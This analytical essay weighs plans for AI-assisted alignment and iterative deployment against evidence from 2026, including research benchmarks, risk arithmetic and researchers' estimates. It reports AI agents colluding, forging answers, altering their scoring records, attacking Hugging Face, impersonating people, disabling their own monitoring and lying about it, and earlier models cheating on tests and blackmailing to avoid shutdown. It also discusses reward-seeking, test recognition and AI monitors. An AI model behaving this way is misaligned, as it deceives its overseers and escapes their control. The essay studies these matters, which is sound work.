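Anthropic's two studies are experiments on chosen problems, while OpenAI has published figures on how much of its researchers' ordinary work agents can finish. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

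OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers AI research at the company in general, not alignment research in particular. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Agents that always completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones would still double their overall success rate, from 23% to 46%, if the routine share of their work grew from 26% to 72%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the actual rise came from such a shift.

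There is some outside evidence that AI assistance is speeding up research. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence METR found most informative. The same article reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement, though they credit the company's Codex agent with helping to produce key insights for the GPT-6.2 Astra model.

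All this supports Leike's expectation that the AI industry would automate research engineering anyway, but it doesn't show that alignment will get its share of the new labour. Work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than any other research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the growth to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so it reflects the company's priorities more than the effect of its agents.

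### Research without a score

AI agents have cheaply done alignment research whose results a program can score, so critics can no longer call that kind of work only a hope. Some of what the agents found also works on models and tests they had not seen. But those successes are weak evidence that AI can do research that people cannot check, and aligning superintelligence is likely to require a good deal of that research.

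*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research done by AI agents could mislead developers even if the agents aren't sabotaging it. The researchers are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a much more capable one. Another is combining hundreds of findings, many of which share the same assumptions, into one estimate of whether the next system is safe. They expect reviewers to miss some of the agents' mistakes. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming. Human researchers would almost never do that, so a reviewer would be unlikely to check for it. Even without wishful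 thinking, the developer could end up with a large body of careful work and an estimate that the risk is low when the system is dangerous.

A few experiments in 2026 tested how well AI does at research when there is no automatic score. *TASTE*, by Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (2026), tested whether models can recognize a good research proposal. Benton also co-wrote the April study. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated them again. The benchmark consists of the 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed greatly and on which the researchers were confident.

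The authors estimate that another human researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's result could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions.

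These figures help explain why agents without much research judgement did so well in the two Anthropic studies. Anthropic suggested after the April study that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste". It can, if a score that is reliable and easy to obtain shows which of 150 attempts worked. Without a score, somebody has to choose among the attempts, and on this evidence most models would choose badly.

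People are not very good at judging proposals either. Before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and kept only the confident ratings, the researchers agreed with one another on just 53% of comparisons. Leike's plan assumes that checking research is easier than producing it, but these experts often could not agree on which of two short proposals was better. A proposal is harder to judge than a finished study, which comes with results. The benchmark also measures only agreement with experts, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to find out whether the experts were right.

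An AI critic can supply the missing score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model learns to plan the best first experiment for a given alignment proposal. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an expert, criticizes and scores each plan. This makes training possible, but the critic's judgment limits how good the model can become. Beyond that limit, the model would be learning to get higher scores without making better plans. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites tests in which AI judges of research were right less than 55% of the time and did worst at checking evidence.

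The fullest test of open-ended work comes from Princeton University, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work. They knew an AI had written it and might have preferred their own approach, but they also knew the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would.

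The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents chose promising ideas, much like the original researchers' ideas. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as findings and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two questions are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models.

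The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. In this case, AI was better at finding faults in research than at producing research without them. This gives some support to Leike's premise about checking, but it comes from a field where human experts could confirm that the faults were real.

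Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test closer to the situation that worries them. Researchers would give an outsider an AI assistant and questions that a specialist can answer reliably but the outsider cannot, then count how often the outsider reaches the specialist's answer. The outsider would be like a person supervising a superintelligence, but a specialist could still check the answers.

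## Learning from deployment and leaving problems until later

Iterative deployment relies on finding and fixing faults that appear only once a system is in use. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker expects AI to become safe in this way, as flying did. He argues that nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine brings an aircraft down, regulators require inspections, and crashes from that cause stop. Engineers also test aircraft in advance, build in redundancy and watch for signs of trouble.

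Decker was criticizing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prevent runaway growth in AI's abilities. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Decker doubts that researchers would find anything deep during a pause, because they learn by working with the systems in question. He argues that nobody is working out how to stop flying saucers from crashing, and that if somebody invents one, engineers will test and patch it like any other aircraft. He recalls that writers on the forum LessWrong in the 2000s pictured a dangerous AI as a discrete block of code and did not foresee machine learning.

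That history supports less than Decker wants it to. By his own account, those writers had identified the basic problem, that an AI might do things people do not want. The technology is also no longer hypothetical. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that AGI might come from techniques already in use, without any new insight into intelligence. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, quotes him as rejecting the attitude that "we'll know how to cross that bridge when we come to it". Christiano thought that building such an AGI might teach people nothing that made alignment easier. One of Decker's readers added that the pause in *AI 2040* would begin when AI was already quite capable, so researchers would have real systems to study. Both sides want researchers to study real systems, but they disagree about whether companies should keep building stronger ones in the meantime.

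### Would it work on you?

Scott Alexander replied to Decker in 2026 with a story that puts him in the AI's place. Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather dim demons make him do clerical work. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. The demons are so pleased that they decide to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. When Decker asks how they will keep control, one demon says that beating has worked so far, and another says that nobody can learn to control strong slaves without strong slaves to practise on. Decker then asks an old scholar whether the humans might obey only while they are weak. The scholar beats him for having the thought and considers the problem solved.

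The beatings change the captive's behavior, but the demons cannot tell whether he has stopped wanting to leave or has learned to hide it. Aircraft inspectors don't have this difficulty, because a crack in an engine mount doesn't close when they inspect it.

Alexander thinks developers are in the demons' position when they train a model on feedback. If parents punish a child for stealing cookies, the child may accept that stealing is wrong or may only learn not to get caught, and the parents see less stealing either way. Training may also reward a model for solving tasks, including some impossible ones, and penalize it whenever the developers catch it cheating. The model then does best by cheating and hiding it well. But Alexander worries less about a single faulty benchmark than about the chance that even competent training, taken as a whole, will push models towards goals nobody intended.

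The story assumes that the captive wants to get out, but whether AI systems have any comparable wish is part of the dispute. Alexander claims only that AI lies somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and that nobody can currently be sure it lacks any particular humanlike motive. He also accepts that good conduct can come from more than reward and punishment, since some people stay honest in trades where honesty loses them money.

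Another of Decker's readers noticed that optimists and pessimists often reason in the same way. Decker thinks current AI is aligned, expects later AI to be much the same but smarter, and concludes that it will be aligned too. Pessimists believe current AI is not aligned and conclude by the same steps that later AI won't be either. Both arguments hold only if what is true of today's systems stays true of much stronger ones.

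### Why a clean record may not carry over

On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes several ways this could fail. One resembles the problem King Lear faces when he has to decide how much of his kingdom to give each of his daughters and can judge them only by how they behave while he is still king. An AI system might likewise behave well as long as people are in charge, and nobody can run a clean test of what it would do if it could take over. Karnofsky also compares experiments on weaker systems to studying human medicine using only lab mice, because a system that can't deceive anyone is a poor subject for research on deception. Systems far more capable than people would be so unfamiliar, he argues, that preparing for them would be like planning for first contact with extraterrestrials.

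He also borrows an analogy from the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please him, and some want to rob him. He has to tell them apart using only a work trial or an interview he designs himself, and the last two groups have every reason to do well in it.

The lab mice problem has shrunk since Karnofsky wrote, because current models can deceive people and researchers can study them doing it. The King Lear problem doesn't shrink in the same way as models become more capable, because it arises when AIs gain power. Giving up the throne let Lear's daughters get away with more without making them any cleverer.

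A developer can't solve Lear's problem by running more tests of the same kind. If a company runs 100,000 independent trials of a system and sees no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.003%. This is because, if the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 100,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.00003.

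But that limit holds only in conditions like those of the trials. Let there be a 20% chance that the result does not carry over to the occasion that matters, when the system could seize power. If it doesn't carry over, let the chance of failure on that occasion be 50%. Then, even if the failure rate is as high as the limit allows in the cases where the result does carry over,

total risk = 0.8 × 0.00003 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

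The total risk is about 10%, which is over 3,000 times the limit the company got from its trials. If it ran ten million trials with no failures, the limit would fall to 0.00003%, but the total would still be about 10%. To reduce the total, the company needs evidence about the 20% or the 50%.

Both figures are invented. An optimist might replace the 20% with 1%, which would lower the total to 0.5%. But the optimist and the critic would then be disagreeing about the generalization gap, and neither could settle that by citing the 100,000 trials.

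Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks critics exaggerate the gap between AI that can't take over and AI that can. In the online exchange where he compared using AI researchers to hiring, he predicted someone would object that developers get only one try. He thinks the sensible version of this objection is that a safety method must at some point carry over from one kind of AI to the other, and he agrees that developers need to have dealt with the problems by then. But he considers that gap much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, then Google's latest model, and a superintelligence. A company that advanced in small steps could test its methods on a system just below the threshold before building one just above it.

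If the two systems are nearly alike, the 20% might fall to 2%, and the total risk to 1%. Gradual progress has this advantage, but the company would then build stronger systems, each of which could also take over. Ten further steps with a 1% risk each would add up to a risk of nearly 10%, unless each safe system made the next step safer, which is the aim of AI-assisted alignment research.

Shah's reply works best if AI systems do not already have goals that conflict with their developers'. In that case, nothing special happens at the threshold, and small steps are safer than large ones. A system that does have such goals would wait for its chance, as Shlegeris granted, however small the steps. Developers also may not know where the threshold is. The argument therefore depends on what today's systems are like, and more evidence about that emerged in 2026 than in any earlier year.

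### What AI agents did in 2026

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The most debated incident was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It ran tens of thousands of copies, each on its own computer with its own task, and did not intend them to communicate.

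Alexander's account of what happened next draws on an investigation by METR. In June, some of the agents found a way to contact one another. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and blocked it, but did not work out what was going on. In July, the agents found a better way, and about 1,200 of them used a shared message board. They realized that some tasks were impossible and discovered how to forge the answers. Then some warned that the scoring system might detect the forgeries, so agents began looking for ways to alter their own records. Several hundred, more than 90% of those on the board at the time, joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for the scoring system's source code. They broke in but did not find it. METR identified 96 agents with falsified records.

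Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, as the software engineer Alex Moon (2026) recounts in *I'm the AGI that's wiping out humanity. Here's how*. OpenAI said that, for the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. That makes the attack less surprising, though both models had apparently also gone through ordinary alignment training, including training in honesty.

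*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two more incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. Some posed as the site's administrator, using an account name that differed from his by one Cyrillic letter. In the other, agents in a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people.

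In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Critics see an escalation. In a September review of the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) trace it from agents getting loose inside OpenAI in May, through large waves of online activity in June, to attacks on other companies in July. They stress that the agents cooperated, sought resources and internet access, and pressured one another. Cotra, whom OpenAI brought in to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, compared the attack with the cheating models had done six months earlier, and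 felt it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would start with the AI company itself.

Others blame the companies' security. Yann LeCun told Fortune, in remarks Moon quotes, that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but he finds it worrying that the agents impersonated people. In November, after most of these cases had become public, *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) still saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Decker argued that an AI that destroyed humanity for its own ends would need robots to keep itself running, and that training a stronger model takes too much computing power for a program to improve itself within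 hours.

LeCun's explanation is compatible with the critics'. Leaky sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that OpenAI had not asked for. The agents were trying to get a good score. Some voiced ethical doubts about attacking Hugging Face, but these doubts very rarely stopped them.

For iterative deployment, the most reassuring fact is that the agents took few steps to hide from people, as opposed to the scoring system. They were not waiting for a chance to take over, since a system with that intention would avoid drawing attention to itself with a failed break-in. Alexander adds that bad habits from one badly built benchmark may not spread far beyond similar tasks, and that companies are trying to fix the fault that caused this incident. Trial and error can work when failures are visible and everyone survives them, as happened here.

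OpenAI made poor use of these conditions. It blocked the agents' channel in June without finding out what they were using it for, and a much larger group of agents found another within weeks. After a crash, aviation authorities look for the cause and tell other airlines about it. By Moody's account, OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki takeover for many months before disclosing it. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not hear until September about an agent's June breach of a Medicare data portal. Decker's comparison describes how companies could learn from such failures, but OpenAI fell well short of it in 2026.

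### Pleasing the grader

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), which studies one possible cause of such behaviour. During training, a person or program called a grader scores a model's work. A model whose goal is to help its users will mostly act like one whose goal is a high score, because graders mostly reward what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the two goals conflict.

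Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

Critics can take this as confirmation of their fear that more training of this kind makes a model more likely to pursue a high score. A defender of iterative deployment can answer that the researchers caught the tendency in a model that could do little harm, measured how it grew and can now test remedies on that model. The defender can also point out that the run left out the safety training a released model would get, so the tendency may not be as strong in the products people use.

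I think the result is more awkward for the developers than for the critics, because a safety test is also a kind of grader.

A model that cares about its grader has reason to do well on a test no matter how it would behave elsewhere, so developers learn less from a good result. They would learn more from tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or from examining its internals.

### Forecasting without a roadmap

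A company that fixes faults as they appear leaves some problems until later. Shah openly defended this. When someone in the exchange asked whether he had a plan for a misaligned superintelligence, he replied that it made no sense to have a plan in the way AI safety researchers use the word. If he had one, he said, it might be to forecast what AI will be able to do and what could go wrong, work out how to deal with it, and repeat. He thought the defences in DeepMind's 2025 paper could work even for superintelligence, mainly those that align the model itself, but he expected problems he had not foreseen.

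His questioner objected that large and important projects usually have a roadmap, and that a more detailed roadmap makes it easier to check whether the plan is consistent and likely to work. Shah said that this matched his experience of projects needing up to about ten person-years of research, but not of large, complex ones. He added that startups, which also have to do something new, aren't usually advised to have a detailed roadmap either. The questioner offered odds of at least 10 to 1 that projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project had, quite early on, a list of their core technical problems and plausible solutions to try. Shah answered that by this standard DeepMind had a roadmap too, in its paper of more than 100 pages, but that hardly anybody outside the company seemed to care whether it was consistent or likely to work.

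By then they were arguing about what counts as a roadmap. The questioner wanted one that dealt with superintelligence, and noted that the paper leaves "goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence" for future work. Shah recalled that "novel risks" was meant to refer to risks other than misalignment. The questioner also asked DeepMind to tell its leaders and the public plainly that it had no roadmap for a misaligned superintelligence, even if it thought it didn't need one. Shah could agree to this without giving up his view, because a company that considers such roadmaps useless should not mind admitting it has none.

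Another participant pointed out that a company that does not intend to hand alignment research over to AI has to assume either that today's most promising methods will keep working however capable AI becomes, or that people will keep up with the research well enough to develop new ones in time. He doubted both. Shah relies on the first assumption, and he may be right, but forecasting and fixing problems does not ensure that today's methods will keep working.

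Boaz Barak also relies on repeated experiments, but he is more worried about how they are going. In March 2026 he published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, whose graphs show his intuitions, not measurements. He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their written specifications, but that alignment was not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. Models were still sometimes dishonest, gamed their rewards and gave way to deliberate attacks. Barak thought developers needed ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, and that this would take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. In his view, they could not wait for AI to do the work, because companies would meanwhile be using AI for increasingly risky jobs.

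Barak's best news was that models had not shown very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use models to monitor other models. He added that developers needed to keep checking this, because scheming models would be hard even to measure. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat their scoring system. Those agents were not serving as monitors, so the incident does not show that AI monitoring fails, but it did involve the collusion Barak had said to watch for.

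In a later post, Barak suggests using aligned AI systems to hold misaligned ones in check. The aligned systems would have to stay ahead and use their lead to keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent "for its type" but sees it as an example of "The Plan is No Plan". As he reads it, developers would be on a better path than the current one, but they would keep improving today's alignment and monitoring techniques and hope for the best. Even that would need the cap on the speed of progress that Barak does not know how to set.

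Mowshowitz is right that the cap is missing and that the rest depends on it. But "no plan" is too strong, because Barak says what the monitoring has to achieve and under what conditions it could. He also volunteers that those conditions don't hold today and that his approach would fail on the current path, so he is a poor example of wishful thinking.

### Warning, time and a method

Leaving a problem until later works only if the company gets a warning it understands, has enough time to respond and finds a method that works. Put the chance of a usable warning at 0.7. Given the warning, let the chance of having enough time be 0.5, and given both, let the chance of finding a method be 0.6. Then

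chance of success = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21

The company would fail about four times in five, even though none of the three numbers looks hopeless. Someone who judged each step separately as "more likely than not" or "about even" might easily put the overall chance of success above 21%. The first number also needs care, because a warning helps only if somebody understands it. OpenAI had a warning in June, when it noticed strange traffic from its agents, but it did not find out what the traffic meant.

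A defender of deferral can object that calculations like this make almost anything look unlikely. A critic can always divide a success into more steps, and the product leaves out every other way for things to go well. The problem might turn out to be easier than expected, for example, or another laboratory might solve it. If a second, independent route has a 30% chance of success, the probability that both routes fail is 0.79 × 0.70, or about 55%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 45%, more than double the original 21%.

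The objection is sound, but routes to alignment are seldom independent. Suppose another laboratory's 30% consists of the same 0.5 chance that there is enough time, and a 0.6 chance of success if there is. Without enough time, both routes fail, so the combined chance is about 38% instead of 45%. If both were certain to have enough time, it would be about 77%. No other change to these numbers would help as much, which is one reason people argue so fiercely about slowing down.

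### Can developers count on more time?

Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI is evidence that the head of a leading company does not expect there to be enough time without deliberate action. Anthropic was still working out in the autumn how to turn some of the ideas into policy, so the call is not yet evidence that there will be enough time. Barak wrote in March that he considered a pause neither feasible nor practical, and he was not confident that governments would use one wisely.

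If no general pause is possible, Alexander's fallback in "Against SURA" is for the safety-minded companies to pause for as long as their lead lasts. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). In Vitalik Buterin's summary of this "Plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the companies first race to build the longest lead they can. They stop just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, make one system as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before their less careful rivals catch up.

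Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this amounts in practice to what less thoughtful people in the industry already say, that "we are the good guys" and should therefore build powerful AI first. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody acted like that. A race for the lead fails his test, because every company that trusts itself has the same reason to speed up. His moral objection also bears on the 0.5, because the companies would be racing towards the danger to gain a pause before it, and rivals who raced in response would shorten that pause.

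In a reply to Buterin quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree on a pause. Even if they agreed, the pause could last no longer than their lead. One critic of Anthropic, CA23, expects the company's lead to be less than a month, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had given itself four years. AI researchers can do a lot in a month. In Anthropic's August study, they needed at most 48 hours to find a treatment for each known fault. They were this fast because researchers already had tests for those faults, but the problems a company leaves until last are likely to be the ones without tests.

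Decker thinks that a pause now would waste the lead. A company that is ahead can spend more on monitoring or delay when something looks risky, and he expects a pause at today's level to look as silly in hindsight as OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. He also argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved. People would need AI to check the AI, then more AI to check the checkers, so a pause that had to wait for proof would never end. But he also says that people cannot prove they understand one another's words, and that they manage because communication is "solved enough". A company could end a pause by the same standard if it said beforehand what evidence would be enough.

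Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause that falls between stopping for good and racing for a lead. One company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if the others did not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition with its rivals. Irving disputes that it is always easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would be promising to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies tend not to do.

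Alexander's fallback has a similar weakness. The companies would have to recognize that AI was about to become dangerous and stop then, even with rivals close behind and the evidence open to dispute. In June, OpenAI saw that agents it had meant to keep apart were communicating. It blocked the channel and was still running the tests in July.

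## Whether developers' estimates follow the evidence

The second premise of the hopium argument is that developers are more confident than the evidence allows. Checking this requires knowing how confident they are, but their published estimates are easy to misread because they refer to different events.

Extinction means nobody survives. In a takeover, AI systems run the world and people can no longer stop them, though many people may live through it. Dario Amodei's phrase, things going "really, really badly", covers both and perhaps other disasters. Someone could therefore consistently put the probability of extinction at 10%, takeover at 20% and a very bad outcome at 25%.

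The figures below come from Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Nolan's report on Jacob Coxon's resignation, and two accounts of what Paul Christiano said in November 2026: *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). David Dalrymple directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

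| Who | When | Estimate | Event | Deadline or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Transformer |
| David Dalrymple | January 2026 | 5–8%, down from 40–50% | AI causes human extinction | Even if alignment makes no further progress | Transformer |
| Ryan Greenblatt | By early 2026 | 7% | Misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | If governments cooperate and the world invests heavily in safety | Transformer |
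| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Nolan |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Within three years, if development goes at full speed | Wells |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | Within one year | Patel |

The wording of a question alone can change such figures a lot. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but a 10% chance when the question mentioned people losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way this could happen, so the second figure should not have been higher than the first.

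The hopium charge is about how confident people are that a company's plan will align a superintelligence, and none of the figures in the table measures that. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and thinks only a superintelligence could do it. If she also sees a 50% chance that somebody builds one in that time, she must think it would kill everyone in one case out of five. If she puts that chance at 20%, she must think a superintelligence would kill everyone in half of all cases. Her 10% is consistent with either view of the plans, so the reasons people give are more informative than their overall estimates.

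### Why Jan Leike became more optimistic

In January 2026, Jan Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He titled the post *Alignment is not solved* and added in the subtitle that it "increasingly looks solvable".

Leike starts with the evidence against this. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. He had taken seriously the possibility that this would produce deceptive systems with goals of their own, and the first models trained heavily this way looked bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on the tests for its code. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler". Most of these models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record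 levels of deception, though Anthropic corrected most of that before releasing the model. Leike was worried enough in 2025 to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, such as Petri's, in which one AI tries to provoke another into behaving badly. The model under test might work as a shopping assistant on the dark web or face imminent shutdown unless it harms people. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

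Leike thought the most important lesson was how little work this had taken. Anthropic dealt with blackmail and similar behaviour by adding some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the model that scores answers. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Anthropic's tests found essentially no such behaviour.

One objection is that the models may have behaved well in audits because they had learned to recognize them. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the models, and for Opus 4.5 it found a set of training data that was causing much of the recognition. After the company removed the data, the model recognized tests much less often and also misbehaved much less. If it had been behaving well mostly because it recognized tests, it should have behaved worse once it recognized fewer of them. Anthropic was also improving the model's alignment in other ways, so this was not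 a clean experiment, but it is better evidence than another good audit score would have been. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models on this point.

His optimism about current models therefore followed the evidence. He became nervous when the models looked bad and relaxed when they improved. Someone determined to be hopeful would more likely have explained the bad signs away.

But the post does not offer similar evidence about superintelligence. Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and had made little progress.

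As in 2022, he proposes to get around this problem with an automated alignment researcher, which he now thinks is in sight. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all of his colleagues' research code and reading most of the transcripts. It had also passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic gives to candidates for its alignment team. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they judged correctly, 75 to 90 people with the tools could do at least as much as 100 without them. That would mean the tools raised output per person by something like 11–33%, which is still a long way from replacing the researchers.

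Leike argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, then an AI as good as people at alignment research could do it too. The conclusion follows from the premise, but nobody has shown that people could do this, or do it in time. Leike writes that AI has begun to automate AI research, and he concedes that capabilities may improve so fast that little time is left for the hard problem.

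### Why Evan Hubinger stayed worried

Two months earlier, Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger had considered many of the same models and remained very worried about later ones. Hubinger thanked Leike, among others, for comments and discussion, so the two knew at least some of each other's arguments.

Hubinger does not object to current models. In an essay published as evhub, he writes that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude. He explains his worry using his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which has the steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo programme further up, and P versus NP higher still. P versus NP is a question about the limits of computation that had been unsolved for over fifty years when Hubinger wrote. If developers only have to train away faults that are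 easy to detect, he considers alignment about as hard as the steam engine and expects them to succeed. He thinks it could easily be as hard as the Apollo programme and doubts, though less firmly, that it is as hard as P versus NP.

His main claim is that results so far have done little to rule out that alignment is an Apollo problem. Developers would probably have fixed the faults of today's models whether it was an Apollo problem or a steam engine problem, so their success is little evidence for one over the other.

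He gives two reasons. The first is that developers have not yet had to oversee a system smarter than they are. A person can read what a current model did and tell whether it was wrong, and developers can use that judgement to train the model. The transcripts can be very long, but a person can understand everything in them. The second is that a model must behave well for the right reasons to keep behaving well where nobody can check. Developers have found models that behaved well for the wrong reasons, but those models often wrote their reasons down in plain words, which made them easy to catch.

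At the start of 2024, Hubinger had estimated the chances of three ways this second problem could become catastrophic. He saw a 5–10% chance that training on text would be enough to produce a misaligned model, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring out a malign character from the many a model can imitate. He gave his highest estimate, 20–25%, to long reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a company, where gaining resources and influence is part of doing well. By November 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because models that only predict text had shown no sign of becoming agents with goals.

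Hubinger does not combine these numbers, but combining them shows that good news about one danger may barely change the total risk. If the three dangers are independent, his original estimates imply a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. He had cut his estimate for the first danger by half or more, but this lowers the range only to 29–39%, because that danger had worried him least. He thought developers had met only an easy version of the second danger and had hardly met the third, because they had done little training on long tasks in the real world.

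Hubinger also expects the second danger to change as models improve. A weak model that turns malign will tend to imitate the villains of science fiction, and he thinks the crude blackmail in recent tests came from something like this imitation. A stronger model could imitate what it believes a real misaligned superintelligence would do, which would include hiding.

One reader of Hubinger's essay denied that developers had learned so little about the hard parts. He argued that the way companies built today's AI has shown that intelligence need not take the form of ruthless optimization, and that reinforcement learning would have to select very strongly for bad behaviour to overcome such a harmless starting point. This is evidence about the third danger as well as the first, but its strength depends on how much reinforcement learning companies eventually do, and the amount is growing. From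 the other side, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easy case, arguing that developers and governments would probably fail even then unless they began to take the risk of extinction more seriously.

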